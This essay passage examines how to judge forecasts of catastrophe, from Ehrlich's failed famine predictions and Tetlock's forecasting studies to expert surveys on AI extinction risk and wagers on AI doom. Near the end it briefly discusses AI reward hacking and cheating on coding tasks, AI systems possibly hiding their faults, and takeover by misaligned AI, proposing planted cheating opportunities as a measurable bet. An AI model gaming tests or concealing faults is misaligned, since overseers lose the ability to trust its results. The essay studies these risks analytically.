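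Food per person also rose, contrary to Ehrlich's forecast. The same article reports that calories per person have risen by 24 per cent while the population has more than doubled, so people now eat about two and a half times as much food in total. In India the increase came mainly from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice together with fertiliser and irrigation. In 1967 Ehrlich had called for an end to emergency food aid to India because he thought its position was hopeless.

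Ehrlich also gave vaguer warnings. In *The Population Bomb*, he wrote that Americans were involved in events leading to famine and "ecocatastrophe", and that "tomorrow we may be destroyed by them". No outcome could contradict that sentence, but readers could at least use the forecasts in the table to find out that he was wrong.

### How he defended the forecasts

Ehrlich admitted that he got some details wrong but stood by his main argument. He had offered to bet that England would disappear, and later said that he would have lost, that people who predict the future get things wrong, and that England was having all kinds of problems anyway. In a 2004 interview he acknowledged that some of the events in his book *The Population Bomb* had not occurred, but said he felt "little embarrassment", pointing out that 58 academies of science had given the same warning in 1994 and that about 600 million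 people were still very hungry. *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) suggests that the book's basic message was even more important than when it came out. Looking back, Ehrlich thought the book had been "way too optimistic".

Ehrlich is right, in his defence, that hunger went on killing people in huge numbers. In 2009 he estimated that it had killed 200 to 300 million people since 1968. That is about 5 to 7 million deaths a year, at most about a third of the slowest rate that fits his forecast for the 1970s. Hunger also killed people before 1968, so a large total doesn't show that population growth made hunger worse, and the falling death rate suggests that it didn't.

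Ehrlich was also right that others shared his concern. Many experts in the 1960s and 1970s thought that population growth threatened civilisation, though they disagreed about how badly. This makes his mistake easier to forgive, but it also means that someone who consulted experts in 1970 would have found considerable support for a forecast that was about to fail.

In *Future Babble* (2010), the journalist Dan Gardner objects to how Ehrlich judged his own predictions. Ehrlich claimed credit for foreseeing AIDS and global warming. But the epidemics he had described would come from overcrowding or from starvation weakening people's immune systems, and AIDS had neither cause. Global warming was one of several scenarios in his writing, and he took no responsibility for the ones that failed. Anyone who publishes enough scenarios can look accurate by counting only the successes.

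### Four parts of a forecast

A forecast of catastrophe can be split into four parts: an input (the trend it starts from), a mechanism (how that trend does damage), a date, and a harm (how bad things will get). Ehrlich's critics and defenders are often talking about different parts.

Ehrlich was right that the population would grow, and the world added over 800 million people in the 1980s. But Simon expected that growth too, so it doesn't favor either man's view.

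In 1968 Ehrlich said that nobody could stop the famines of the next decade, because farmers could not raise output as fast as the population grew. Instead, food per person rose by about a quarter while the population doubled, so for several decades his mechanism failed. His admirers can still say that he was merely early, and a late disaster is a smaller forecasting error than no disaster. That defence would be reasonable if food per person had stayed flat. Something such as exhausted soils or a changed climate may eventually reverse the rise, but that would be a new forecast.

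The forecast was wrong about the mechanism, and also about the harm and its date. A forecaster who predicts the input correctly but gets the mechanism wrong is usually wrong about the harm too.

### Do pessimists forecast worse than optimists?

Ehrlich is one man, and a fair test of pessimists needs forecasts from many people, collected before the outcomes were known. Over nearly twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who analysed politics and economics for a living. He usually asked them to give probabilities for three outcomes, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying the same. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

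On average, the experts Tetlock studied barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome an equal chance, which he compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and they did worse than simple statistical rules. They did beat undergraduates, but Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the undergraduates' forecasts were dreadful. The experts also gave too much probability to change and to rare events, more so than well-informed people from outside the field. A catastrophe is usually both a change and a rare event, so this is a reason to discount an expert who predicts one.

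Accounts of Tetlock's study disagree about whether optimists forecast better than pessimists. In a 2007 public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock reported that optimists did no better or worse. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes a passage to the same effect from the book Tetlock later wrote with Gardner, the critic of Ehrlich. But two readers of Tetlock's 2005 book, Bayesian Investor in *Book review* (2006) and Swedroe in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, report that optimists tended to be more accurate. LeCompte's review of the 2005 book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that moderates forecast better than people at either extreme.

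Optimists may have had an edge in Tetlock's data that he thought too small to repeat. The period could also explain an edge of that size. His experts were forecasting from the 1980s onwards, when the Cold War ended without a war and apartheid ended without the bloodbath many people feared. Optimists did well in those years but might have done badly between 1910 and 1940. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that subject matter affects the result, since optimists are notoriously bad at predicting when software will ship.

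Tetlock did find that accuracy varied with how people thought. Using terms from the essayist Isaiah Berlin, he distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes forecast better, especially compared with hedgehogs making long-range forecasts in their own field. His examples of hedgehogs include "environmental doomsters", who think we are running out of everything, and "cornucopian boomsters", who think we can find a cheap substitute for anything. Nobody scored Ehrlich and Simon in this way, but these descriptions fit them very well. On this evidence, Simon had the same bad forecasting habits as Ehrlich, even though he won the bet.

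Tetlock also compared how much people changed their beliefs after a failed forecast with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs made 19 per cent of the required change and foxes 59 per cent. Someone who in 1980 gave Ehrlich's view of metal prices a 50 per cent chance should have lowered that to about 33 per cent after the bet, because the result was about twice as probable on Simon's view. A typical hedgehog would have lowered it to about 47 per cent and a typical fox to about 40.

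Tetlock found that the experts who appeared most in the media were also the most overconfident. Ehrlich, a regular guest on *The Tonight Show*, fits that pattern. People who judge catastrophists by the famous ones are therefore judging them by the group most likely to be wrong. The same problem arises when people judge optimists by the famous ones.

Hedgehogs occasionally predict events that nobody else foresaw. Tetlock's examples include the civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but he also lists many predicted wars and depressions that never happened. LeCompte reports that no reasonable amount of extra credit for bold correct predictions made up for the wrong ones. That settles the question of accuracy, but not quite whether to listen to hedgehogs, because accuracy scores treat a false alarm and an unforeseen war as the same kind of error, and a government deciding whether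 to store grain would not.

### The tournament on human extinction

Tetlock's questions were mostly about politics over a few years, while Ehrlich's worst fears, like those of AI pessimists, were on a much larger scale. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to study forecasts of such catastrophes. Its 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on questions that resolve within about two years.

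Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament forecast 172 outcomes, from next year's technology to human extinction by 2100, then argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Rewards for accuracy about 2100 would come too late, so the institute also experimented with rewarding participants who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what the others would say. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the institute's follow-up posts report the median answers. Catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

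| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

People with the best forecasting records were much less alarmed than the specialists. This is the most direct evidence for discounting people who predict catastrophe, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

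Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on short-range questions. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's better short-term forecasters were also better at longer range, but the longer range was only a matter of years. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether the skill carries over to long-range questions. Other forecasters with good records disagree with the Tournament's. Samotsvety, a small group that does very well in public forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, provided that no other catastrophe came first. The Tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 2.13 per cent. The questions differ, but hardly by enough to explain so large a gap.

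The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Just over half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that specialists who agree to spend months debating extinction with strangers may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that extinction is coming.

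Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for participants in the Tournament. Even a small fraction of it would matter, because the dispute is over whether the probability is 0.4 or 3 per cent.

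The institute found that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Someone who understands what opponents believe has probably listened to them, so this is some evidence for the lower estimates. But the result could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do, and anyone who does so while holding a typical view will guess others' answers well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the Tournament, reports that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was, as one would expect if they were projecting their own views onto others.

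Karger and colleagues also noticed that these believers made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people make bolder forecasts when they run less risk of being embarrassed by them. That would fit many people who predict catastrophe, though not Ehrlich, who made extreme short-term forecasts. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is more capable than people should expect a few ordinary years first, and would give the same pattern of answers without any fear of embarrassment.

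### Who was right by 2025?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups on these questions and finds them almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

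Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so badly. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the scores that AI systems reached, and the superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

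On each of these four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. A fair combined ratio is somewhat above 3 or 4 to 1 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, which is too high because the questions all depended on the same burst of progress, and a forecaster who missed it would do badly on all four.

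The two groups tied overall partly because the experts had expected too much from green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the superforecasters by a factor of about 30 and the experts by about 60. Expecting fast change made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Two decades earlier, Tetlock had found that the experts he studied also overpredicted change.

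Two crude rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue", did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Simon also liked to project trends forward. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Both rules would have missed any catastrophe that did occur.

The institute then tested whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried than inaccurate ones. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. With about 170 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a weak link, and three years of questions are a noisy measure of anyone's skill. But if predicting catastrophe were a sign of generally bad judgement, a correlation should have shown up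 here. People who worried more about AI also worried more about engineered diseases and nuclear war. This may reflect temperament or a considered belief that humanity handles dangerous technology badly.

### Being right about capability

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same four parts as Ehrlich's.

| Part | Ehrlich's version | How it turned out | The AI pessimist's version |
|---|---|---|---|
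| Input | Population will grow fast | Right | AI systems will become much more capable, soon |
| Mechanism | Food supply cannot keep up | Wrong | Training gives AI systems aims that differ from ours, and people cannot correct them in time |
| Date | The 1970s, or by 1985 | Wrong | Often none, or "soon after someone builds superhuman AI" |
| Harm | Hundreds of millions starve | Wrong | Everyone dies, or people lose control for good |

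The pessimists have a strong case on the pace of AI progress. Besides the Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025 it asked them how well the best AI system would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one quarter's set of problems within weeks of the survey closing. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

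A reader pointed out that this result rests on only 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five of them. When the institute asked its question, the four leading systems had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. A system that really solves 14 per cent of such problems will still get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and several companies were trying. On its own, the result is weak evidence that the panel was too cautious. It is more convincing alongside the Tournament's results, which point the same way on four other measures.

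When a predicted technology arrives, people should raise their estimate of its harm only to the extent that they had doubted it would arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 40 per cent chance to superhuman AI arriving this century, a 25 per cent chance that it then escapes human correction, and a 50 per cent chance that this kills everyone, which makes a 5 per cent chance overall. If superhuman AI arrives, their estimate should rise to 12.5 per cent and no further, because its arrival is no evidence about the other two steps. Someone who was already certain that it was coming should not change their estimate at all.

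So the news matters most to people who felt safe because they thought powerful AI was far away. The Tournament included such people. When superforecasters assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI, to above 1.5 per cent. That is still about half of the median expert's estimate without that assumption, so most of the disagreement must be about the mechanism and the harm.

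Other attempts to close the gap have run into the same difficulty. METR (2025), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, described significant disagreement about what such measurements imply for society. To find out where the disagreement lay, it ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters with the Forecasting Research Institute. In a separate project, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together on the near-term questions most likely to change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other.

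People who predicted rapid AI progress deserve more credit than Ehrlich does for predicting population growth, which almost everyone expected. Many informed people doubted that AI would advance this fast, and those who predicted it showed that they understood something about the technology that others had missed. That is a reason to take their views on how AI would cause a catastrophe more seriously than a stranger's. But it does not test those views, and Ehrlich lost the wager despite knowing a great deal of biology.

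### When a good record proves little

Every forecast of human extinction whose date has passed has failed, but this would be true however large the danger had been, because a correct forecast would have left no one to record it. Suppose humanity had faced twenty separate dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. It would survive all of them about 12 per cent of the time, and the survivors would look back on twenty false alarms, just as they would if the dangers had all been imaginary. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their survival as some evidence that the risk was low, but it is clearly worth less as evidence than an ordinary track record.

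The argument that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction doesn't help Ehrlich. A famine that killed hundreds of millions would leave billions of survivors, so his failed predictions count in full. The argument helps AI pessimists only when they predict extinction. If they also expect smaller disasters first, people would survive to record those, and their absence after a long enough time would count against the forecast.

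A predicted catastrophe may also fail to happen because people heeded the warning, as with the ozone layer. Ehrlich's admirers can make a similar claim for him because birth rates fell after he raised the alarm, but he had ruled out that defence by writing that no crash programme could prevent the famines. He also forecast tens of millions of deaths in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and called for population control there, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. The result is close to a natural experiment, because the country never adopted compulsory population control and the mass starvation he forecast did not happen.

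The same check works for other warnings that people heeded. Someone who claims that a warning averted a disaster should be able to show that people did roughly what the forecaster said was necessary, and did it before the predicted date. This is easy to show for ozone but may become very hard for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI, so their claim would go untested if nobody ever built it. If companies build it with elaborate safeguards and nothing terrible follows, one side will credit the safeguards and the other will say there was never any danger.

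Sceptics reply that these arguments excuse bad forecasters at least as well as good ones, and Tetlock's research supports them. LeCompte lists seven excuses that Tetlock heard from experts whose forecasts had failed, including that they were right about everything except the timing, that they were nearly right, and that they had made "the right mistake" given the stakes. Hedgehogs used such excuses more than foxes did. Tetlock called the result an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens. A catastrophist who attributes every year of survival to luck and every averted disaster to the warning is reasoning this way. Simon came close to doing the same when he excluded trends that governments had interfered with.

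The reply is right that if survival can't count against a forecast of extinction, it can't count in its favour either, so the forecaster has no track record to cite. People then have to judge the argument for the mechanism directly, along with any nearer forecasts the same person is willing to make. Some nearer forecasts have already been recorded. The next large group of Tournament questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts gave it 9 per cent.

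## Can a bet about AI risk be built on the same model?

A bet about AI could copy most of the 1980 design if both sides expect to be alive when it is settled. A bet between someone who forecasts catastrophe and someone who doubts it can't copy all of it, because Simon and Ehrlich each relied on the other being alive and able to pay in 1990.

| Feature | In 1980 | In a bet about AI |
|---|---|---|
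| A public number | Published metal prices and the CPI | Several groups measure what AI can do, but they keep revising their methods, and nobody publishes a "danger index" |
| A proxy both sides accepted | Ehrlich's side had doubts about metals but signed | The two sides disagree about what counts as a warning sign |
| The pessimist chose the items and dates | Ehrlich's side picked all five metals and the decade | Possible, but many AI pessimists decline to name a date |
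| A payoff in proportion to the change | A bigger price fall meant a bigger cheque | Easy for a test score, impossible for extinction |
| A loser able to pay in either outcome | Rising metal prices would not have stopped Simon from paying | If the pessimist is right about extinction, nobody pays or collects |

An AI pessimist who picked the test could not complain afterwards that the optimist had rigged it. But Ehrlich had a date in mind, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares forecast what will happen if superhuman AI is built, so humanity's survival to a particular date does little to test their claim.

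### Paying the pessimist first

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around the payment problem by having Caplan pay first. In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for CPI inflation, if AI with aims its makers did not intend has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have been able to spend the $100 before the world ended.

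Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, prints the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. They cover some strange cases:

- If the government abolishes the CPI or its figures become worthless, the two will agree on another index.
- If an AI has fooled everyone into thinking that all is well, the world still counts as surviving.
- If someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, Caplan wins, though he would have nobody to collect from.
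- If Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to his main heir, provided that the heir inherits more than $200.

Under the most important clause, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan would therefore win even if an AI disaster killed nine people in ten. Even the worst famines Ehrlich forecast would have counted as survival. A pessimist who expects mass death or a permanent loss of control, but not extinction, should not accept these terms.

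In Caplan's 2026 bet with Greg Colburn, Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Caplan thinks this is a much better deal for him than the 2017 bet, because he will double his money in less than four years instead of about thirteen. He adds that AI pessimists should also like their side better than they did then, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

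### What does accepting the bet reveal?

The 2017 stakes can't be read directly as odds. Because money earns interest, $200 in 2030 is worth less than $200 in 2017, even after inflation. Yudkowsky's promise to repay twice what he received therefore doesn't necessarily mean he thought doom by 2030 was at least as likely as not.

Suppose the optimist pays X now and the pessimist repays Y after T years if the world survives, with both sums in real dollars. At a real interest rate of r, the pessimist could cover a certain repayment by setting aside Y ÷ (1 + r)^T today. But he thinks there is a probability p that he will never have to repay, so the expected cost to him is only (1 − p) times that amount. He breaks even when this cost equals what he receives:

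X = (1 − p) × Y ÷ (1 + r)^T

Solving for p gives the break-even probability of doom:

p = 1 − X(1 + r)^T ÷ Y

The pessimist expects to gain by taking the money if he thinks the probability of doom is above p, and to lose if he thinks it is below p.

At 2 per cent real interest, $100 grows to $129 in 13 years. So $129 of the $200 repayment is an ordinary loan with interest, and the remaining $71 is a penalty for being wrong. The break-even probability is the penalty's share of the repayment, or about 35 per cent. At 5 per cent interest, the loan grows to $189, leaving a penalty of $11 and a break-even probability of about 6 per cent. *Betting on bad futures*, an earlier discussion of such wagers, also divides the repayment into the original sum, interest and a penalty.

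The penalty disappears at a real interest rate of about 5.5 per cent. Caplan says he sees the bet as mainly about whether real rates stay below that level.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid in 2030 | Term | Break-even at 2% interest | Break-even at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 35% | 6% |
| Caplan and Colburn | $250 | $500 | Just under 4 years (4 used here) | 46% | 39% |

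The right interest rate depends on the person. Someone with savings in government bonds might use 2 per cent. Someone with credit-card debt pays far more than 5 per cent, so Caplan's $100 would have been a cheap loan for them even if they thought doom impossible. The most we can infer from the 2017 bet is therefore that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above some figure between roughly 6 and 35 per cent. Even that assumes he took the bet for the money, but the terms require Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world to survive and is trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to make that happen.

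The bet reveals even less about Caplan. If the world ends, he loses his $100 whether he sent it to Yudkowsky or put it in bonds, so he only needs to compare the two if the world survives. In that case the bet beats bonds that pay less than 5.5 per cent. An investor who put the chance of doom at 50 per cent would also prefer the bet. Caplan makes nearly the same point when he says he would have offered these odds on the end of the world from any cause.

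A pessimist's probability of doom is also irrelevant to his choice between the bet and a bank loan. He would repay neither if the world ended, so he should take the cheaper one. A pessimist who could borrow at 3 per cent above inflation had no financial reason to borrow from Caplan at 5.5.

Colburn's bet is better evidence of strong belief. He is in effect borrowing at 19 per cent a year or more above inflation, which makes financial sense only if he puts the chance of doom before 2030 at around 40 per cent or higher. The short term strengthens this evidence, because interest has less time to build up and the break-even probability barely depends on the rate. Still, a campaigner might accept bad terms for the publicity, or because he thinks $250 spent on preventing a disaster now does more good than $500 in 2030.

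A pessimist who loses might also fail to pay, as Kirkpatrick Sale apparently did. The optimist loses the same amount whether the borrower defaults or the world ends. At 5 per cent interest, Caplan does better than bonds on the 2017 bet only if he is more than 94 per cent sure of being repaid. On the Colburn bet, about 61 per cent is enough.

A third party could hold the repayment from the start, but this would make the bet pointless for the pessimist. He would receive $100 and lock up $200 of his own, leaving him with $100 less to spend until 2030. Pledging a house avoids this, since he can go on living in it, but the two sides would need a legally enforceable contract.

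Suppose humanity is still here in 2030. If a pessimist had given doom by then a 35 per cent chance and an optimist had given it almost none, survival was about 1.5 times as probable on the optimist's view. If the pessimist had said 50 per cent, this likelihood ratio would be 2, roughly the same as in the metals bet. A prepaid bet can produce strong evidence only if the pessimist is nearly certain of doom by a particular date, and presumably few pessimists are.

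### Feast or famine

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is closer to the 1980 model. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did.

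Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with the CPI. Leaving interest aside, Karnofsky should accept if he thinks his chance of winning is above one in six. Output would have to grow by about 7.2 per cent a year for 20 years to quadruple, and Karnofsky believes he would have lost the same bet over every earlier 20-year period.

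Nobody needs to prepay, because both men could be alive and solvent after a boom, a slump or neither. If one of them dies before the bet is settled, no money is owed, but a substitute judge still names a winner. The bet does give up other features of the 1980 design. Caplan himself, rather than a published figure, will decide whether it is "plausible" that output crossed a threshold. They agreed to this because official statistics might miss some production, such as goods that AI systems make in space for purposes of their own. The payoff also changes abruptly at the thresholds. As one of Caplan's readers joked, Karnofsky would get nothing if output reached 3.99 times its 2024 level.

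The bigger limitation is that Karnofsky wins if there is either a boom or a collapse, so a win for him would show that AI (or something else) had mattered a great deal, but not that AI was dangerous. The terms suit his beliefs but not a dispute about catastrophe.

### Whose window, and whose yardstick?

If nobody can collect on a bet about extinction, the two sides could bet on a proxy, as Simon and Ehrlich did. The most obvious candidate is how fast AI is improving. METR measures this with "time horizons". It gives AI systems software tasks, records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and calculates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

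METR (2026) published new estimates in January, using a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on the first year included.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR had no new estimates for the oldest models, so the 2019 row uses its old estimates for models released before 2023. In the new estimates, the leading system, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Projecting that forward two years gives about 70 hours of human work (less than two working weeks) on the trend since 2019, 255 hours on the trend since 2023, and 1,600 hours (about forty working weeks) on the trend since 2024.

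In a bet on whether the doubling time is under 100 days, the pessimist would win with data from 2024 onwards and the new tasks. He would lose with the same starting year and the old tasks, or with either set of tasks if the data started in 2023. Adding and removing tasks lowered METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement but acknowledges that it measures something slightly different.

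Tests of AI capability can become unreliable within months, a problem the metals bet didn't have because a pound of tin was the same thing in 1990 as in 1980. METR released new tasks in January 2026, and by May its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

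Another November report by METR has a baseline problem like that of the wager's 1980 starting date. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the figure as Simon could check Ehrlich's sheet of prices.

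Even with a fixed window and a fixed set of tasks, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024, so a window that opens that year starts in the easier range. This may explain part of the rapid doubling since then.

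METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A bet that AI will reach a 100-hour horizon by some date is therefore riskier for both sides than a bet on the rate of growth.

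The gap between tests and ordinary work is wider still. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that AI systems complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, and nine minutes at Google, 80 per cent of the time. Projections from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Someone who expects slow progress could win a bet on Naam's measure while someone who expects fast progress wins one on METR's.

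### Would either side change its mind?

Simon rejected most of Ehrlich's 15 trends because they measured conditions rather than the effects of those conditions on people. Any proxy for AI catastrophe is open to the same objection, and which side would raise it depends on the proxy.

Some pessimists treat rising capability as evidence of doom. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post, Zvi Mowshowitz responds to METR's report on Anthropic by calling the situation "rather grim". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) He writes that progress that fast would probably cause everyone to die. Barnett and colleagues would take the same numbers as a sign that their business plan is succeeding. Both sides expect AI to become very capable, so if it does, that is little evidence for either side over the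 other (the likelihood ratio is near 1).

Caplan is a different kind of optimist, who doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon. Rapid progress would count against that view, so a bet on AI capability could settle part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. It could not settle whether powerful AI would kill people, and it would settle almost nothing between Yudkowsky and Barnett.

Counting incidents would not change either side's mind, though incidents seem a more promising basis for a bet because they involve actual harm. Barnett and colleagues discount the episodes that Yudkowsky and Soares list, partly because such behaviour is rare. They also think that strange behaviour by AI systems when users try to trick them is weak evidence about future systems in ordinary use. They would be impressed by AI systems plotting to kill everyone, but they say people rarely, if ever, catch any system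 doing this. Counting good behaviour would not change minds either, because Yudkowsky and Soares discount most of it.

The number of serious AI incidents can rise even as each use becomes safer. If AI use triples and the rate of incidents per use halves, the total rises by 50 per cent. Incidents also provoke responses, as high metal prices do. OpenAI says that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up after its response to an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If incidents then became rarer, optimists would see Simon's mechanism at work, but pessimists could say that the systems had learned to hide their faults.

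Optimists could bet on economic growth because they expect AI to make people richer, but growth wouldn't count against pessimists who expect a boom before a catastrophe. The Manifold question about Yudkowsky includes a two-year wait to allow for this.

The best subject for such a bet may be how often AI systems cheat. Barnett and colleagues name reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, among the most plausible future risks, and Yudkowsky and Soares list cheating on coding tasks among their warning signs. The optimists' account implies that developers will patch the problem until it becomes rare, even as systems grow more capable. The pessimists' account implies that it will persist or become harder to detect. To settle the bet, an independent group could plant opportunities to cheat in a set of tasks and count how often new systems take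 them. The result would be weak evidence about extinction, but the two sides have reason to expect different results, which they lack in bets on capability or growth.

### Rules for a better bet

The 1980 bettors agreed on the measure beforehand. People betting on AI must also specify which version of a test they will use, because a later revision can change the winner, as the Met Office's new temperature data nearly did for James Annan. But AI tests become obsolete, sometimes quickly. A five-year bet tied to METR's January 2026 tasks would have had an obsolete test by May. The two sides can appoint a judge to choose a replacement, but this gives the judge power over the outcome, as William Patrick had when he decided what "convergence" meant.

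Using several windows protects both sides from an unusual year. For example, a bet could settle in three parts, in 2028, 2031 and 2035, and use yearly averages instead of one day's figures. But overlapping windows usually give the same result, as the 99 metals windows showed, so three settlements may be little better than one. Later settlements also keep the bet open for longer, and a pessimist who expects the end of the world by 2030 gains nothing from them.

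Spreading the bet over many items would have protected both Simon and Ehrlich from the collapse of the tin cartel. How much it helps depends on how closely the items move together. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, then n items carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, fifteen AI tests give less information than two independent ones. Adding more coding tests would help very little, but adding a measure of fraud or of failed safety checks might help a good deal. The parties must negotiate every item, though, and Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second list.

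The payoff should also treat a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite, so that neither side starts with an advantage. The 1980 basket did not do this, but paying on the logarithm of the change would. The contract would then need a cap on the buyer's loss, which would otherwise be infinite if the measure fell to zero.

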